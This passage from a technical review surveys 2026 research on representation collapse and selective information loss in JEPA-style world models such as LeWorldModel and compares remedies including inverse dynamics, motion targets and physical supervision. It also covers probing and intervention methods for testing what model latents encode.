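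They then repeated LeWorldModel's four visual tasks with new splits of the data and three training runs each. For models with up to 192 coordinates, the success rates were as follows, with the number of coordinates used in planning in brackets:

| Task | LeWorldModel, full width | LeWorldModel, best fixed width | Adaptive LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 88.2% (192) | 95.0% (32) | 100.0% (8) |
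| Push-T | 92.7% (192) | 92.7% (160) | 96.0% (53) |
| Reacher | 83.7% (192) | 84.5% (160) | 85.8% (49) |
| Cube | 68.7% (192) | 72.3% (96) | 79.0% (16) |

Across three model sizes, the adaptive model beat the best fixed width in all 12 comparisons, by up to about 7 percentage points. It used 56% fewer coordinates on average, though it used more in one comparison. The gains on Reacher were small enough to be noise. On Two-Room, narrowing LeWorldModel to 32 coordinates already removed more than half of its failures, which supports Maes and colleagues' suspicion that forcing simple data to fill many coordinates does harm.

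A narrow latent is only part of the explanation. When Achituve and colleagues kept the learned prefixes but went back to ordinary SIGReg, success on the cube task fell by about 8 points and the average prefix grew from 16 to 128 coordinates. Fixing the probabilities of the prefix lengths in advance also gave worse results on Push-T and the cube task. The learned lengths were usually similar for all episodes of a task, so the evidence that the model benefits from adapting them to each episode is weaker.

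This does not weaken the protection against total collapse, because the mixture target still penalizes a constant encoder. It allows the later coordinates to be empty but requires the active prefix to vary. An empty coordinate does no harm if the others hold everything that matters, as with the superfluous latents of a VAE.

A short prefix can still cause a different failure, in which the planner ignores something the model has recorded. The planner compares only the active coordinates with the goal, so if the model recorded the warning light in coordinate 40 and planned with the first 16, the planner would ignore the light. Training discourages this, because the first 16 coordinates have to predict coordinate 40 of the next latent. But the light would be only a small part of that prediction, and the model might predict almost as well without it.

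## Models that avoid total collapse and still lose parts of the state, 2026

SIGReg, the penalty in LeWorldModel, stops the encoder from giving every frame the same latent, but it does not control which information the latents encode. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* with a task involving two balls. A white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls. A red ball moves only when the agent pushes it, and the agent has to bring it to a green target without hitting the white one. Planning therefore requires the positions of both balls.

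They trained LeWorldModel on this environment and compared pairs of frames. For each pair, they measured the distance between the two latents and the distance between each ball's two positions. The rank correlation between these distances was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. The latents varied widely, so the encoder had not collapsed. But even when the target was four steps away, the planner brought the red ball to it in only 1.1% of trials.

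A latent can contain a position even when the correlation is near zero. On the Reacher arm task, the same measure is 0.01 for LeWorldModel, yet a linear probe recovers the fingertip's location almost perfectly and the planner succeeds 84.8% of the time. Probes give better evidence that the red ball's position is missing. A nonlinear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.06 with the red ball's true position, compared with 0.9999 for the white ball. The red ball's position is therefore an omitted variable, and the model shows selective information loss, meaning that its latents vary healthily overall but leave out part of the state. Limited capacity can't explain the loss, because the latent has 128 numbers and the two positions need only four.

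### What a penalty on the overall distribution cannot detect

In *AVL-JEPA*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the problem in terms of marginal and conditional distributions. SIGReg and VICReg act on the marginal distribution of the latents, pooled over all frames, but planning depends on conditional quantities, such as how the change from one latent to the next depends on the action. An encoder that ignores everything the actions change can still produce a healthy marginal distribution, as long as the images differ in other ways.

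Suppose one coordinate of the latent can record either the workshop's wall colour or its warning light, as +1 or −1. Either way, each value occurs half the time, so the marginal distribution and the SIGReg penalty are the same. The prediction loss is zero for the wall colour, which doesn't change between frames. If the light switches at random between frames, the best prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1. The total loss is therefore lower when the coordinate records the wall colour.

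Qiao and colleagues also point out that the prediction loss never requires the encoder to separate two observations that lead to the same predicted future under every action in the training data. If the recorded robots never tried a particular door, the encoder can represent it the same way whether it is locked or unlocked, but a planner needs that information to decide whether to use the door.

Vlad Sobal and colleagues reported in 2022 that JEPAs tend to encode slow or fixed features and neglect faster ones. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, found the same bias in LeWorldModel using three simple games whose states have only six to eight variables. They measured what the model encoded with probes, whose error is normalised so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. In Pong, LeWorldModel with its default settings kept the slowly changing score (0.003)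 but lost the fast ball (0.999). An encoder with random, untrained weights scored 0.143 for the ball, so training had removed information that the untrained encoder preserved.

A model can lose part of the state without any sign of it in the training loss. In a game where a dinosaur jumps over cactuses, the probe error for the dinosaur's position fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then rose to 1.0 by 20,000 and stayed there.

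The white ball that LeWorldModel kept is always moving, so a preference for slow features does not fully explain the two-ball result. The ball's path is predictable without knowing the actions, which may have made it easier to learn, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this. With six white balls instead of one, the latent distances no longer tracked either colour.

### Training the latents to give object positions

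The most direct remedy is to specify what the latents must contain. During training, Zhu and colleagues attach a small network, called the Fourier head, which has to recover the position and size of every important object from the latent. They describe each object by a box b, made up of its centre, width and height. For several fixed frequencies ω, the head predicts two sums over the objects i:

Σ_i cos(ω·b_i) and Σ_i sin(ω·b_i)

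Swapping two identical balls doesn't change the sums, so objects that look alike don't need to be numbered. A plain sum of positions would also have this property, but it would give the same total for balls at 1 and 3 as for two balls at 2. With a frequency of 1, the cosine sums for these scenes are −0.45 and −0.83, so the head's target is different for each.

The squared error of these predictions is added to the LeWorldModel loss with a weight of 0.1. It is computed on latents from both the encoder and the predictor, so the predictor also has to preserve the positions. The head is not needed after training.

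With the head, success in the two-ball task rose from 1.1% to 92.4%, and the probe's correlation with the red ball's position rose from 0.06 to 0.9998. Success rose from 2.7% to 81.2% with three white balls and from 1.9% to 67.2% with six. The model with the head did worse on longer plans. When the target was eight steps away, it succeeded in 62.1% of trials with one white ball and 13.0% with six.

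Most of this gain comes from the position labels rather than the Fourier sums. With three white balls, a head that predicted the boxes in an arbitrary order still reached 76.8% success. The main experiments used labels from the simulator, not from the automatic labelling system that Zhu and colleagues also built from existing vision models. Random errors in the boxes lowered success with three white balls only from 81.2% to 75.9%.

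The main limitation is that someone must decide in advance which objects to label. If nobody labels the warning light, the head does not train the encoder to keep it. The labels can also cause the encoder to retain less information about other things. With three white balls, the nonlinear probe's correlation for their positions fell from 0.95 to 0.92 when the head was added, even though the head's targets included those positions.

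Even when the latents contain the positions, the planner may not use them as the task requires. The distance to the goal latent does not explicitly penalise collisions. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept a position head during planning and penalised predicted collisions. With three white balls and 20,000 training episodes, the share of collision-free runs rose from 85.8% to 93.4%, but overall success rose only from 61.8% to 64.1%.

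### Recovering the action from the latents

Sensorimotor World Models, a 2026 method by Petr Ivashkov, Randall Balestriero and Bernhard Schölkopf, uses inverse dynamics in place of SIGReg. A small network has to infer the action from the latents of two consecutive frames, which requires a record of the actions but no object labels. If the encoder maps every frame to the same latent, the network can do no better than guess the average action. With two equally common actions, −1 and +1, that guess has a squared error of 1, so a constant encoder no longer gives zero loss.

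Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, changed what the action decoder sees. It receives only the difference between two latents:

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ ‖decoder(z_{t+1} − z_t) − a_t‖²

In the full version, the decoder infers five consecutive actions from the difference between latents five steps apart, and λ is 10. When λ was 0, the model nearly collapsed and almost never succeeded at Push-T, a block-pushing task.

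Zhang and colleagues worry that a decoder given both latents can infer the action from clues in a single frame. For example, if the recorded robot always stops when the warning light is on, the decoder can infer "stop" from the light without using the robot's motion. Delta-JEPA's decoder instead gets the difference between the latents, where anything that stays the same cancels out, so it has to use what changed. This raised success on Push-T from 76.5% to 89.1%. The gain was 4.1 percentage points on Two-Room and about 1 point or less on Reacher and on moving a cube with a robot arm. In the warning-light example, though, using the difference also removes a training signal that would have pushed the encoder to represent the light.

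Inverse dynamics favours information about whatever the agent's actions change. Zhang and colleagues' probes show a mild version of this on Push-T. A linear probe's estimates of the agent's location had a correlation of 0.998 with the truth for Delta-JEPA and 0.991 for LeWorldModel. For the block's location, the correlation was lower for Delta-JEPA (0.929) than for LeWorldModel (0.979). A nonlinear probe recovered the block's location from Delta-JEPA with a correlation of 0.994, so most of the information was still there, but in a form the linear probe could not fully recover. In the cube task, a linear probe located the cube much more accurately with Delta-JEPA than with LeWorldModel (0.983 against 0.765), so inverse dynamics does not always lose information about the objects an agent handles.

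The loss is much more severe in Pong. Karmann and colleagues found that Sensorimotor World Models kept the two bats, which the agent controls, almost perfectly, with an error of 0.002, but lost the ball and the score completely. The bats affect the ball when they hit it, but in most pairs of frames the bats' movement is enough to infer the action. A search for better hyperparameters barely changed this result. The workshop's warning light could easily be lost in the same way.

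### When actions are enough in theory

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, ask when conditioning on actions is enough to recover the true state. They assume the observation reveals the whole state and the random influences on different state variables are independent. Their training objective rewards accurate probabilities for the next latent and high entropy, meaning latents that are as spread out as possible. They prove that, at the best solution, each latent corresponds to exactly one state variable, possibly in a different order and on a different scale.

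For a state with d variables, the proof requires 2d + 1 actions whose effects on the variables' next-step distributions are sufficiently independent. Two ball positions make four variables, so at least nine actions would be necessary.

This condition also rules out variables that the agent doesn't affect. The proof compares how the distribution of each variable changes from one action to another. For the white ball or the warning light, that change is zero, so the condition fails. It also fails for a variable with Gaussian noise if the actions change its mean but not its variance. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for many ordinary control tasks.

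A model can keep a variable even when the condition fails, because the condition is there to prevent the latents from mixing several variables together, and a mixture can still contain all the information. Liu and colleagues have a separate result that requires no variation between actions: if training reaches the theoretical minimum of their objective, the latents keep all the information about how past states and actions affect the current state. LeWorldModel does not meet that result's assumptions, because its latents usually have many more dimensions than the state and SIGReg tests their distribution only approximately, one batch at a time.

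### Predicting the difference between frames

MotionJEPA keeps changing objects in the latents whether or not the agent controls them, and it needs no labels. Karmann and colleagues subtract each frame from the next, which removes everything that stayed still. One encoder turns this difference image into a short list of numbers, d_t. Another network has to predict d_t from the ordinary latents of the two frames, so those latents must contain what moved. The complete loss is

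L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + 0.25 SIGReg(z) + 2 SIGReg(d) + 0.5 ‖d̂_t − d_t‖²

Without SIGReg on d, the difference encoder could output a constant, which is trivial to predict. SIGReg on z is meant to keep static features that the difference image cannot show.

The benefit was clearest in a golf game where the player has to steer a ball past moving obstacles on a wooden background. The errors below are again 0 for perfect recovery and about 1 for none. Karmann and colleagues searched for the best settings of LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor World Models but used the same settings for MotionJEPA in every game:

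| Encoder | Player's ball | Moving bars | Moving cross | Wood background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Sensorimotor World Models | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

LeWorldModel mostly kept the background, and Sensorimotor World Models kept only what the player controls. MotionJEPA kept everything, but its predictor then lost part of it, with error rising to 0.26 for the bars and 0.35 for the cross after five rollout steps.

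Karmann and colleagues also tested planning on four robot tasks. They put a section of wood texture behind each scene. It stayed fixed during a run but changed between runs. LeWorldModel tends to encode slow features like this, and its average success rate was only 20.4%. Inverse dynamics reached 77.2%, MotionJEPA 81.8%, and the two combined 86.4%. On Push-T, inverse dynamics alone did best, at 83.6% against 78.4% for MotionJEPA. In these tasks the agent moves itself or an object it can push or grasp, so they hardly test the main weakness of inverse dynamics.

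### Keeping action information when images are noisy

AVL-JEPA, short for "action-grounded vision-invariance latent", combines inverse dynamics with training on noisy images. In its first stage, Qiao and colleagues add an action loss with a weight of 5 to LeWorldModel's prediction and SIGReg losses. The action decoder subtracts the output it would give if the latent had not changed, so two identical latents always produce an estimate of zero. As in Delta-JEPA, the decoder has to rely on the change between latents.

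The second stage adds slight noise to the current image in about two thirds of cases and trains the predictor to output the same future latent as it would from the clean image. The model could do this by discarding any information that the noise disturbs, including the robot's position. To prevent that, Qiao and colleagues freeze the action decoder but keep its loss, so the latents must still encode the action in the form the decoder learned earlier.

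They then tested the models with noise more than three times as strong as any they had used in training. The success rates in per cent were:

| Model | Push-T, clean | Push-T, noisy | Two-Room, clean | Two-Room, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 96.0 | 15.3 | 88.4 | 65.7 |
| Action loss only | 95.5 | 10.0 | 92.8 | 76.0 |
| Noise training only | 91.6 | 31.3 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| AVL-JEPA | 96.0 | 81.5 | 93.2 | 88.7 |

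The rise from 15.3% to 81.5% on noisy Push-T depends on both parts of the method. LeWorldModel was trained without noise, and noise training accounts for some of the gain, so 31.3% is the fairer baseline. The method also raised Push-T success from 14.0% to 62.0% under a change in colour saturation not seen in training. It helped much less with brighter images, where success on Reacher was 14.7%, against 11.6% for LeWorldModel.

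Qiao and colleagues call the failure they address "causal dynamics information collapse". That name is questionable for Push-T, because LeWorldModel could hardly have succeeded in 96% of clean trials if it had lost the effects of actions. The experiment mainly shows that the model's use of that information was fragile.

Qiao and colleagues used an erasure test to examine the predictions more directly. They took 100 states from Two-Room and predicted the result of the same 12 action sequences from each. They found the directions in latent space along which these predictions differed most, removed those directions, and checked whether the model could still identify the sequence that moved the agent furthest. They scored mistakes by regret, the share of the largest possible movement that the model's choice missed.

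Before any erasure, regret was 0.061 for AVL-JEPA and 0.152 for LeWorldModel. Removing AVL-JEPA's five leading directions raised its regret by another 0.061, while removing five random directions raised it by less than 0.015. For LeWorldModel, removing the five leading directions changed little, and removing 20 reduced regret by 0.042. The largest differences between LeWorldModel's predictions were therefore mostly unhelpful for this choice, whereas AVL-JEPA's carried information needed to make it. The test covers only how far the agent moves, but planning also depends on whether the agent moves towards the goal.

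### Supervising the physical state and its consequences

In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) divide selective information loss into three failures and measure how often each occurs. In physical invariance collapse, a change in appearance, such as a change in brightness, reverses a comparison that the latents previously got right. In physical distinguishability collapse, the latents place a physically distant state at least as close as a nearby one. In counterfactual dynamics collapse, the model does not properly separate its predictions for actions with clearly different results.

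Two failed attempts to move a cube show why it helps to separate encoder errors from predictor errors. In one, LeWorldModel chose a plan that left the cube 10 cm from the goal, although another candidate would have left it 1.49 cm away. When Zeng and colleagues encoded images of the two actual outcomes, the worse one was closer to the goal in latent space (a distance of 207, against 345 for the better one), so the error came from the encoder. In the other attempt, the encoder ranked the actual outcomes correctly, but the predictor's forecasts of them were ranked in the wrong order.

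PhyLatent adds five losses to LeWorldModel:

- one keeps the latent similar when only the image's appearance changes
- one predicts physical quantities, such as robot and object positions, from both encoded and predicted latents
- one aligns the predicted future with the encoded future
- one separates the predictions for different action sequences
- one trains a network to remove noise from future latents with the help of the prediction.

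The loss that separates actions assumes that different actions should have different results, but a robot pressed against a wall may stay still whichever way it pushes. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

On the cube task, PhyLatent lowered the failure rate for invariance from 19.6% to 11.0%, for distinguishability from 45.5% to 32.8%, and for counterfactuals from 14.5% to 7.7%. Both distinguishability failure rates are high, since choosing at random would give 50%. Average planning success over four tasks rose from 79.92% to 86.54%. Most of this gain came from the cube and Two-Room tasks, while success on Reacher and Push-T hardly changed.

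Better scores on these measures did not always improve control. Removing the loss that aligns predicted and encoded futures improved the distinguishability rate on the cube task to 28.9% but lowered success from 81.7% to 79.3%. Using only the physical-state loss raised success on the cube and Two-Room tasks almost as much as the full method did, but lowered it on Reacher from 82.3% to 67.2%.

The same comparison also makes it hard to argue that physical labels are necessary. Zeng and colleagues found average success rates of 85.67% for Sensorimotor World Models and 86.33% for Sub-JEPA, a variant of LeWorldModel that applies the Gaussian penalty to random subspaces instead of the whole latent space. Neither uses the simulator's state, yet PhyLatent leads Sub-JEPA by only 0.21 percentage points. The labels also cover only what the designer chose. On Two-Room, PhyLatent received only the agent's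 position, and its performance dropped sharply when the background or textures changed.

### Comparing results on the shared tasks

Four of these methods were tested by their own developers on the same simulated tasks, each against its own run of LeWorldModel. The success rates with ordinary images, in per cent, were:

| Task | Fourier head | Delta-JEPA | AVL-JEPA | PhyLatent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
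| Two-Room | 84.0 → 86.0 | 74.9 → 100.0 | 88.4 → 93.2 | 83.2 → 96.8 |
| Push-T | 91.2 → 95.2 | 84.5 → 89.1 | 96.0 → 96.0 | 84.5 → 85.5 |
| Reacher | 84.8 → 89.6 | 79.9 → 81.3 | 86.4 → 85.2 | 82.3 → 82.2 |
| Cube | 66.4 → 70.0 | 64.1 → 79.3 | 73.2 → 78.2 | 69.7 → 81.7 |

LeWorldModel's score varies between studies by more than 13 points on Two-Room and 11 on Push-T, which is more than most of the improvements. Sub-JEPA's success rate on Push-T varies even more, from 63.7% in Zhang and colleagues' tests to 89.5% in Zeng and colleagues'. The studies used different training lengths and didn't all use the same planner settings, so ranking the methods by comparing final scores across columns would be a mistake.

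Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The Fourier head's 4-point gain on Push-T is ten extra successes in 250 trials. Most of these results come from preprints by the methods' developers, and all the planning tests took place in simulation.

The evidence that selective information loss occurs is stronger than the evidence for any particular remedy. Zhu et al. and Karmann et al. found it in different environments, with probes that could read some variables almost perfectly and others not at all. The results for inverse dynamics also have some support from competitors, since Karmann et al. and Zeng et al. both found that it improved average planning success over LeWorldModel. Balestriero co-authored both *MotionJEPA* and *Sensorimotor World Models*, so the comparison by Karmann et al. is not fully independent.

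### Losing motion with a frozen encoder

A predictor may not move an object even if the encoder keeps the object's position. *Frozen Flows Forget* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ODEWorld, a model that predicts videos of a robot arm handling objects. Its encoder and decoder are frozen, and only the predictor learns. The predictor moves the latent step by step from the first frame towards a goal image. The decoder redraws the scene well from the latents of real frames, so those latents contain most of what is visible.

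The pretrained predictor still never moved the object. When Chen and colleagues trained it further with a loss on the latents alone, the object moved in sudden jumps, with 68% of its movement in three of the 64 steps. They attribute the jumps to the training signal. The model learns from only about five frames of a demonstration that can last 275, so the loss hardly constrains when the movement should happen.

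The proposed remedy, DART, keeps the same training frames but also decodes the predictions. It adds the pixel error of the decoded images and a comparison of visual features in different regions. In tests on 100 demonstrations, the share of image change in the three largest steps dropped from 34.5% to 14.5%, closer to the 9.3% in the real videos. Total motion rose from 11% to only 29% of the amount in the real videos.

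These figures come from one training seed. With a second seed, pixel error again improved slightly, but both measures of motion got worse. The share of motion in the three largest steps rose from 17.3% to 22.5%, and total motion fell. The evidence that DART restores motion is therefore mixed, although on the five hardest demonstrations most of its runs had smoother motion than the better of the two earlier models.

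A model can even lower its pixel error by leaving movement out. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels and is equally likely to be in any of five places that don't overlap. A prediction that puts it in one of them is wrong four times out of five and gets 200 pixels wrong each time, so its average error is 160 pixels. A prediction that leaves the object out always gets 100 pixels wrong. Similarly, of all the variants that Chen and colleagues trained, the one with the lowest pixel error had the least motion. They would have chosen it as the best if they had not set a target for the timing of motion before training began.

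## Tests that go beyond counting active latents, 2022 to 2026

Active units and KL terms do not show what information a latent holds or whether the predictor responds to it. In the two-ball task, LeWorldModel's latents varied widely but left out the red ball. Researchers train probes on a model's latents to test whether it has kept a particular fact. They then change the latents and measure how its predictions shift, which tests whether the model uses that fact. To check whether the predictions are right, they compare them with what the encoder computes from later frames.

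### What a probe can show

To check whether the latents record the workshop's warning light, researchers run the trained model on many recordings, save its latents, and train a probe to predict the light's state from them. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the latents, while a nonlinear probe is usually a network with one or two hidden layers. Researchers should score the probe on whole runs left out of its training, because neighbouring frames are so alike that a probe can otherwise score well by memorizing its training frames.

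A probe accuracy of 87.8%, an example from *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), means little without a comparison. If a probe predicts whether a light is on, and the light is off 88% of the time, always answering "off" would score slightly higher. Researchers also probe an untrained copy of the network, because even random features preserve much of the input. For an upper limit, they can train a separate network to predict the property from the raw input.

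A shuffled control tests whether a probe is memorising. In the version Belinkov describes, each word gets a random label that the probe can only memorise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed this test for language models in 2019. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 90% and 55% has a selectivity of 35 points, while a larger one that scores 95% and 85% has only 10. Hewitt and Liang found that nonlinear probes tend to have low selectivity. Other researchers reply that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. Their argument is somewhat persuasive for world models, because the predictor is a nonlinear network and may be able to use information that a linear probe can't detect.

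*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a failed probe is weak evidence that a fact is missing. Suppose two latents are each +1 or −1 at random, and the light is on when their signs match. Neither latent alone correlates with the light, so a linear probe does no better than chance. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply the two and be right every time.

A probe's success can also mislead. If the light in all the recordings was on only in green workshops, a probe for the light could work by detecting the wall colour. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a probe for grammatical category may be detecting which word it is. The remedy is to test on recordings where the light and the wall colour vary separately.

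Even a probe that reads the right fact doesn't show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that information can be left over from earlier processing and never reach a later computation. Belinkov cites an experiment in which researchers erased properties such as parts of speech from a language model by repeatedly training a linear probe and removing the directions it relied on. Erasing a property that probes could read well did not always affect the model's performance much.

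### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) followed up their probes with interventions. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which two players alternately place black and white discs. The model received each move as one of 60 symbols and was given neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. For a version trained without any games that used a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the model can't have relied on memorising whole games.

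They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network.

To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activations x in small steps:

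x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error relative to a board with one tile changed, and α is the step size. The researchers repeated the update until the probe's output for that tile changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They had to make the change in each of the last five layers, because later layers would otherwise use activations that still described the old board.

They compared the N moves that were legal on the altered board with the model's top N predictions, and counted the illegal moves it included plus the legal ones it missed. With the intervention, the model averaged 0.12 errors on boards that can occur in a game and 0.06 on boards that can't, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without it. The impossible boards make this strong evidence, because the model could not have memorised which moves were legal on them. The edits may also have changed something the probe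 didn't measure, but a side effect is unlikely to produce almost exactly the right list of moves.

The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe works if it classifies them as "mine" or "yours" instead. If +1 stands for "mine" and for "black to move", and −1 for their opposites, a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, as in the example of the two latents above.

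### Changing a latent and measuring the effect

Researchers can intervene on a world model's latents in several ways. Clamping holds a latent at one value, such as its average, throughout a rollout. Swapping replaces the latent's value with the one it takes in another recording. Resampling draws a new value at random, and removal deletes the latent or a direction in latent space. Genie's comparison of inferred with random latent actions is a resampling test, and AVL-JEPA's erasure test is a form of removal.

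The choice of replacement value affects the result. If a latent is +1 when the warning light is on and −1 when it is off, replacing −1 with a value swapped in from a run with the light on should raise the forecast probability that the arm sweeps from 0 to 1. Resampling returns the same value half the time, so the average change is only 0.5. Clamping at the average sets the latent to 0, which never occurs in training, so the predictor might output anything. Swapping seems the safest choice, although the new value may still be inconsistent with the other latents.

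An intervention may have no effect because the model holds a second copy of the information. Once the robot has seen the light, an RSSM also stores that fact in its memory, so the test has to swap both the memory and the stochastic latent. Swapping only the latent a few steps later will change nothing, even if the model uses the light.

The same approach works for actions. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) feeds 32 random actions to the predictor from the same starting latent. It divides the variance of the predictions across actions by their average squared distance from the starting latent. If every action moves the latent to the same place, the ratio is 0 however far it moves. The ratio was 0.00038 in a model that could not plan and 0.56 to 0.61 in a repaired version. A probe for the position of the pusher, the object the agent controls, was off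 by 163 pixels in the first model and 8.5 pixels in the second. An error of 163 pixels is about the same as always guessing the average position.

In *A semantic belief-state world model for 3D human motion prediction*, Chaudhry (2026) tried clamping and resampling on a recurrent model that takes 30 frames of human motion and predicts the next 15. Like an RSSM, the model has a deterministic memory and a stochastic latent. Its KL term levelled off above zero during training, which Chaudhry takes as a sign that the latent had not collapsed. This is weak evidence, because even an uninformative latent can have a positive KL term.

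Chaudhry also reports interventions on the latent. With the latent fixed at its mean, the model produced the same coherent motion every time. Sampling from the prior produced different, anatomically valid futures. Disturbing the latent partway through a rollout shifted the phase of the movement without breaking the pose. Chaudhry concludes that the latent controls meaningful features of the motion, but describes the changes without measuring them. Fixing the latent at its mean also removes only the randomness, because the mean is recomputed from the memory at every step and any information in it remains.

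Chaudhry also tested a version of the model without the latent. Its predictions froze into a still pose in 42% of cases, compared with 4% for the full model, and its average error in joint position was 78.4 millimetres, compared with 61.3. But random noise could explain much of the difference in freezing, because fresh noise at every step keeps the memory changing. A more informative test would swap the latents inferred from different people's movements and measure how much worse the forecasts become.

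### Probes and ablations in video encoders

In large encoders, the result of a probe depends heavily on which layer it reads. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2, a JEPA trained on video, and VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of videos. One task was to distinguish ordinary videos from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or change shape. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy jumped from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output, so probing only the last layer would underestimate how much of this information the encoder contains.

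In simple videos of a rolling ball, probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but they could read direction only from about the depth where they could also detect impossible events. Joseph and colleagues found that the probes for direction and for impossible events relied on nearly perpendicular parts of the latent space, with no more overlap than expected between random subspaces. The network may therefore not use direction to spot impossible motion.

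Both tasks depended on attention to nearby parts of the video. Blocking attention to the nearest time steps in the critical layers reduced accuracy on impossible videos from 78.3% to 51.9%, but reduced accuracy at classifying still images only from 33.7% to 30.3%. Blocking nearby attention in both space and time reduced the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14 and hardly affected image classification.

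The balls' direction of motion was also hard to remove or change. Each time the researchers removed the features that one probe used, a new probe could still find the direction of motion in the remaining features, until they had removed roughly 40 to 50. They also tried to make the encoder represent every ball as moving in one chosen direction. Before any change, a separate probe's readings differed from that direction by 82.9° on average. Changing the features found by up to five probes left the error above 50°, while using 20 probes reduced it to 11.9°. If removing a single direction from a model's representation has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the variable.

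Joseph and colleagues used probes on the encoder to measure the effects of blocking attention and of changing the direction. They did not test whether V-JEPA 2's own predictor would forecast a different path for the ball. They also trained new predictors on the output of each layer, and those trained on the middle layers were best at detecting surprising events. But a new predictor may learn to use the latents differently from the original one.

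### Comparing rollouts with later observations

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested the predictor directly. They call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let f be the true transition from one state to the next, f̂ the learned predictor, and r the map from the true state, through the observation, to the latent. The first condition is

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state s and action a. It means that predicting the next latent gives the same result as letting the world move and then encoding it. If the latent is ten times a cart's position, and an action moves the cart from 2 to 3, the predictor must turn 20 into 30. The second condition is that r is injective, so that different states always have different latents.

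To measure the first condition, they use latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of an episode and predicts H steps ahead using the recorded actions. The researchers then compare the predicted latent ẑ with the latent z that the encoder computes from the real observations up to that step. For each coordinate j, they add up over episodes e:

V_j = Σ_e (z_ej − z̄_j)²

R_j² = 1 − Σ_e (z_ej − ẑ_ej)² / V_j

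LRC(H) = Σ_j V_j R_j² / Σ_j V_j

where z̄_j is the average of coordinate j over episodes. This simplifies to 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total variation. An LRC of 100% means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average latent, and a negative score is worse than that.

The experiments used DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks: Pendulum and CartPole, in which the agent has to swing up a pole, and Reacher. Each model had one version trained on images and another trained on the true state. With four random seeds for every combination, this made 72 trained models. The test set for each task had 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with random actions. Because DreamerV3's predictions are stochastic, they were averaged over 500 rollouts for each episode.

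Some of the CartPole results show how far reward and rollout accuracy can come apart:

| Model | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel | One image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

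In the last two rows, TD-MPC2 earns a high reward even though its 30-step rollouts are almost useless, while LeWorldModel's rollouts are accurate but its reward is low. TD-MPC2 has a learned policy and value estimate that can make up for bad forecasts, whereas LeWorldModel relies on planning alone. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that accuracy over 30 steps isn't enough to plan a complete swing-up. LRC also measures each model in its own latent space, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

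They conclude that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. The evidence on these tasks is strong for models that learn from images. LeWorldModel with the true state as input comes fairly close to a counterexample on CartPole, where its 30-step LRC was 99.9%.

### Missing velocities and tangled states

Probes helped to explain why images made prediction harder. The researchers expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled targets. The control can do little better than guess, so 100% means that the probe recovered no useful information. Hewitt and Liang's control instead measures how much a probe can memorise. In most conditions, the error was between 0 and 7% for positions and between 3% and 22% for velocities. The model has to infer velocity from several frames, and when TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel received only one,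 their velocity error on CartPole rose to about 130%.

Giving these models the true velocities along with the images reduced the error to 1–2%. TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8% with three frames of input, but its reward hardly changed. DreamerV3's LRC fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, possibly because the velocities reached its posterior but not its prior.

In another experiment, the models received the complete state, including velocity, after it had passed through up to three layers of an invertible mixing function. The mixing preserved all the information, but each number no longer corresponded to a single physical quantity. LeWorldModel solved CartPole with no mixing or one layer, and failed with two or three. Its position error was about 0.5% with one layer and over 1.5% with two. A model can therefore fail the task even when its probe result looks almost perfect.

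### Why a collapsed model can score well

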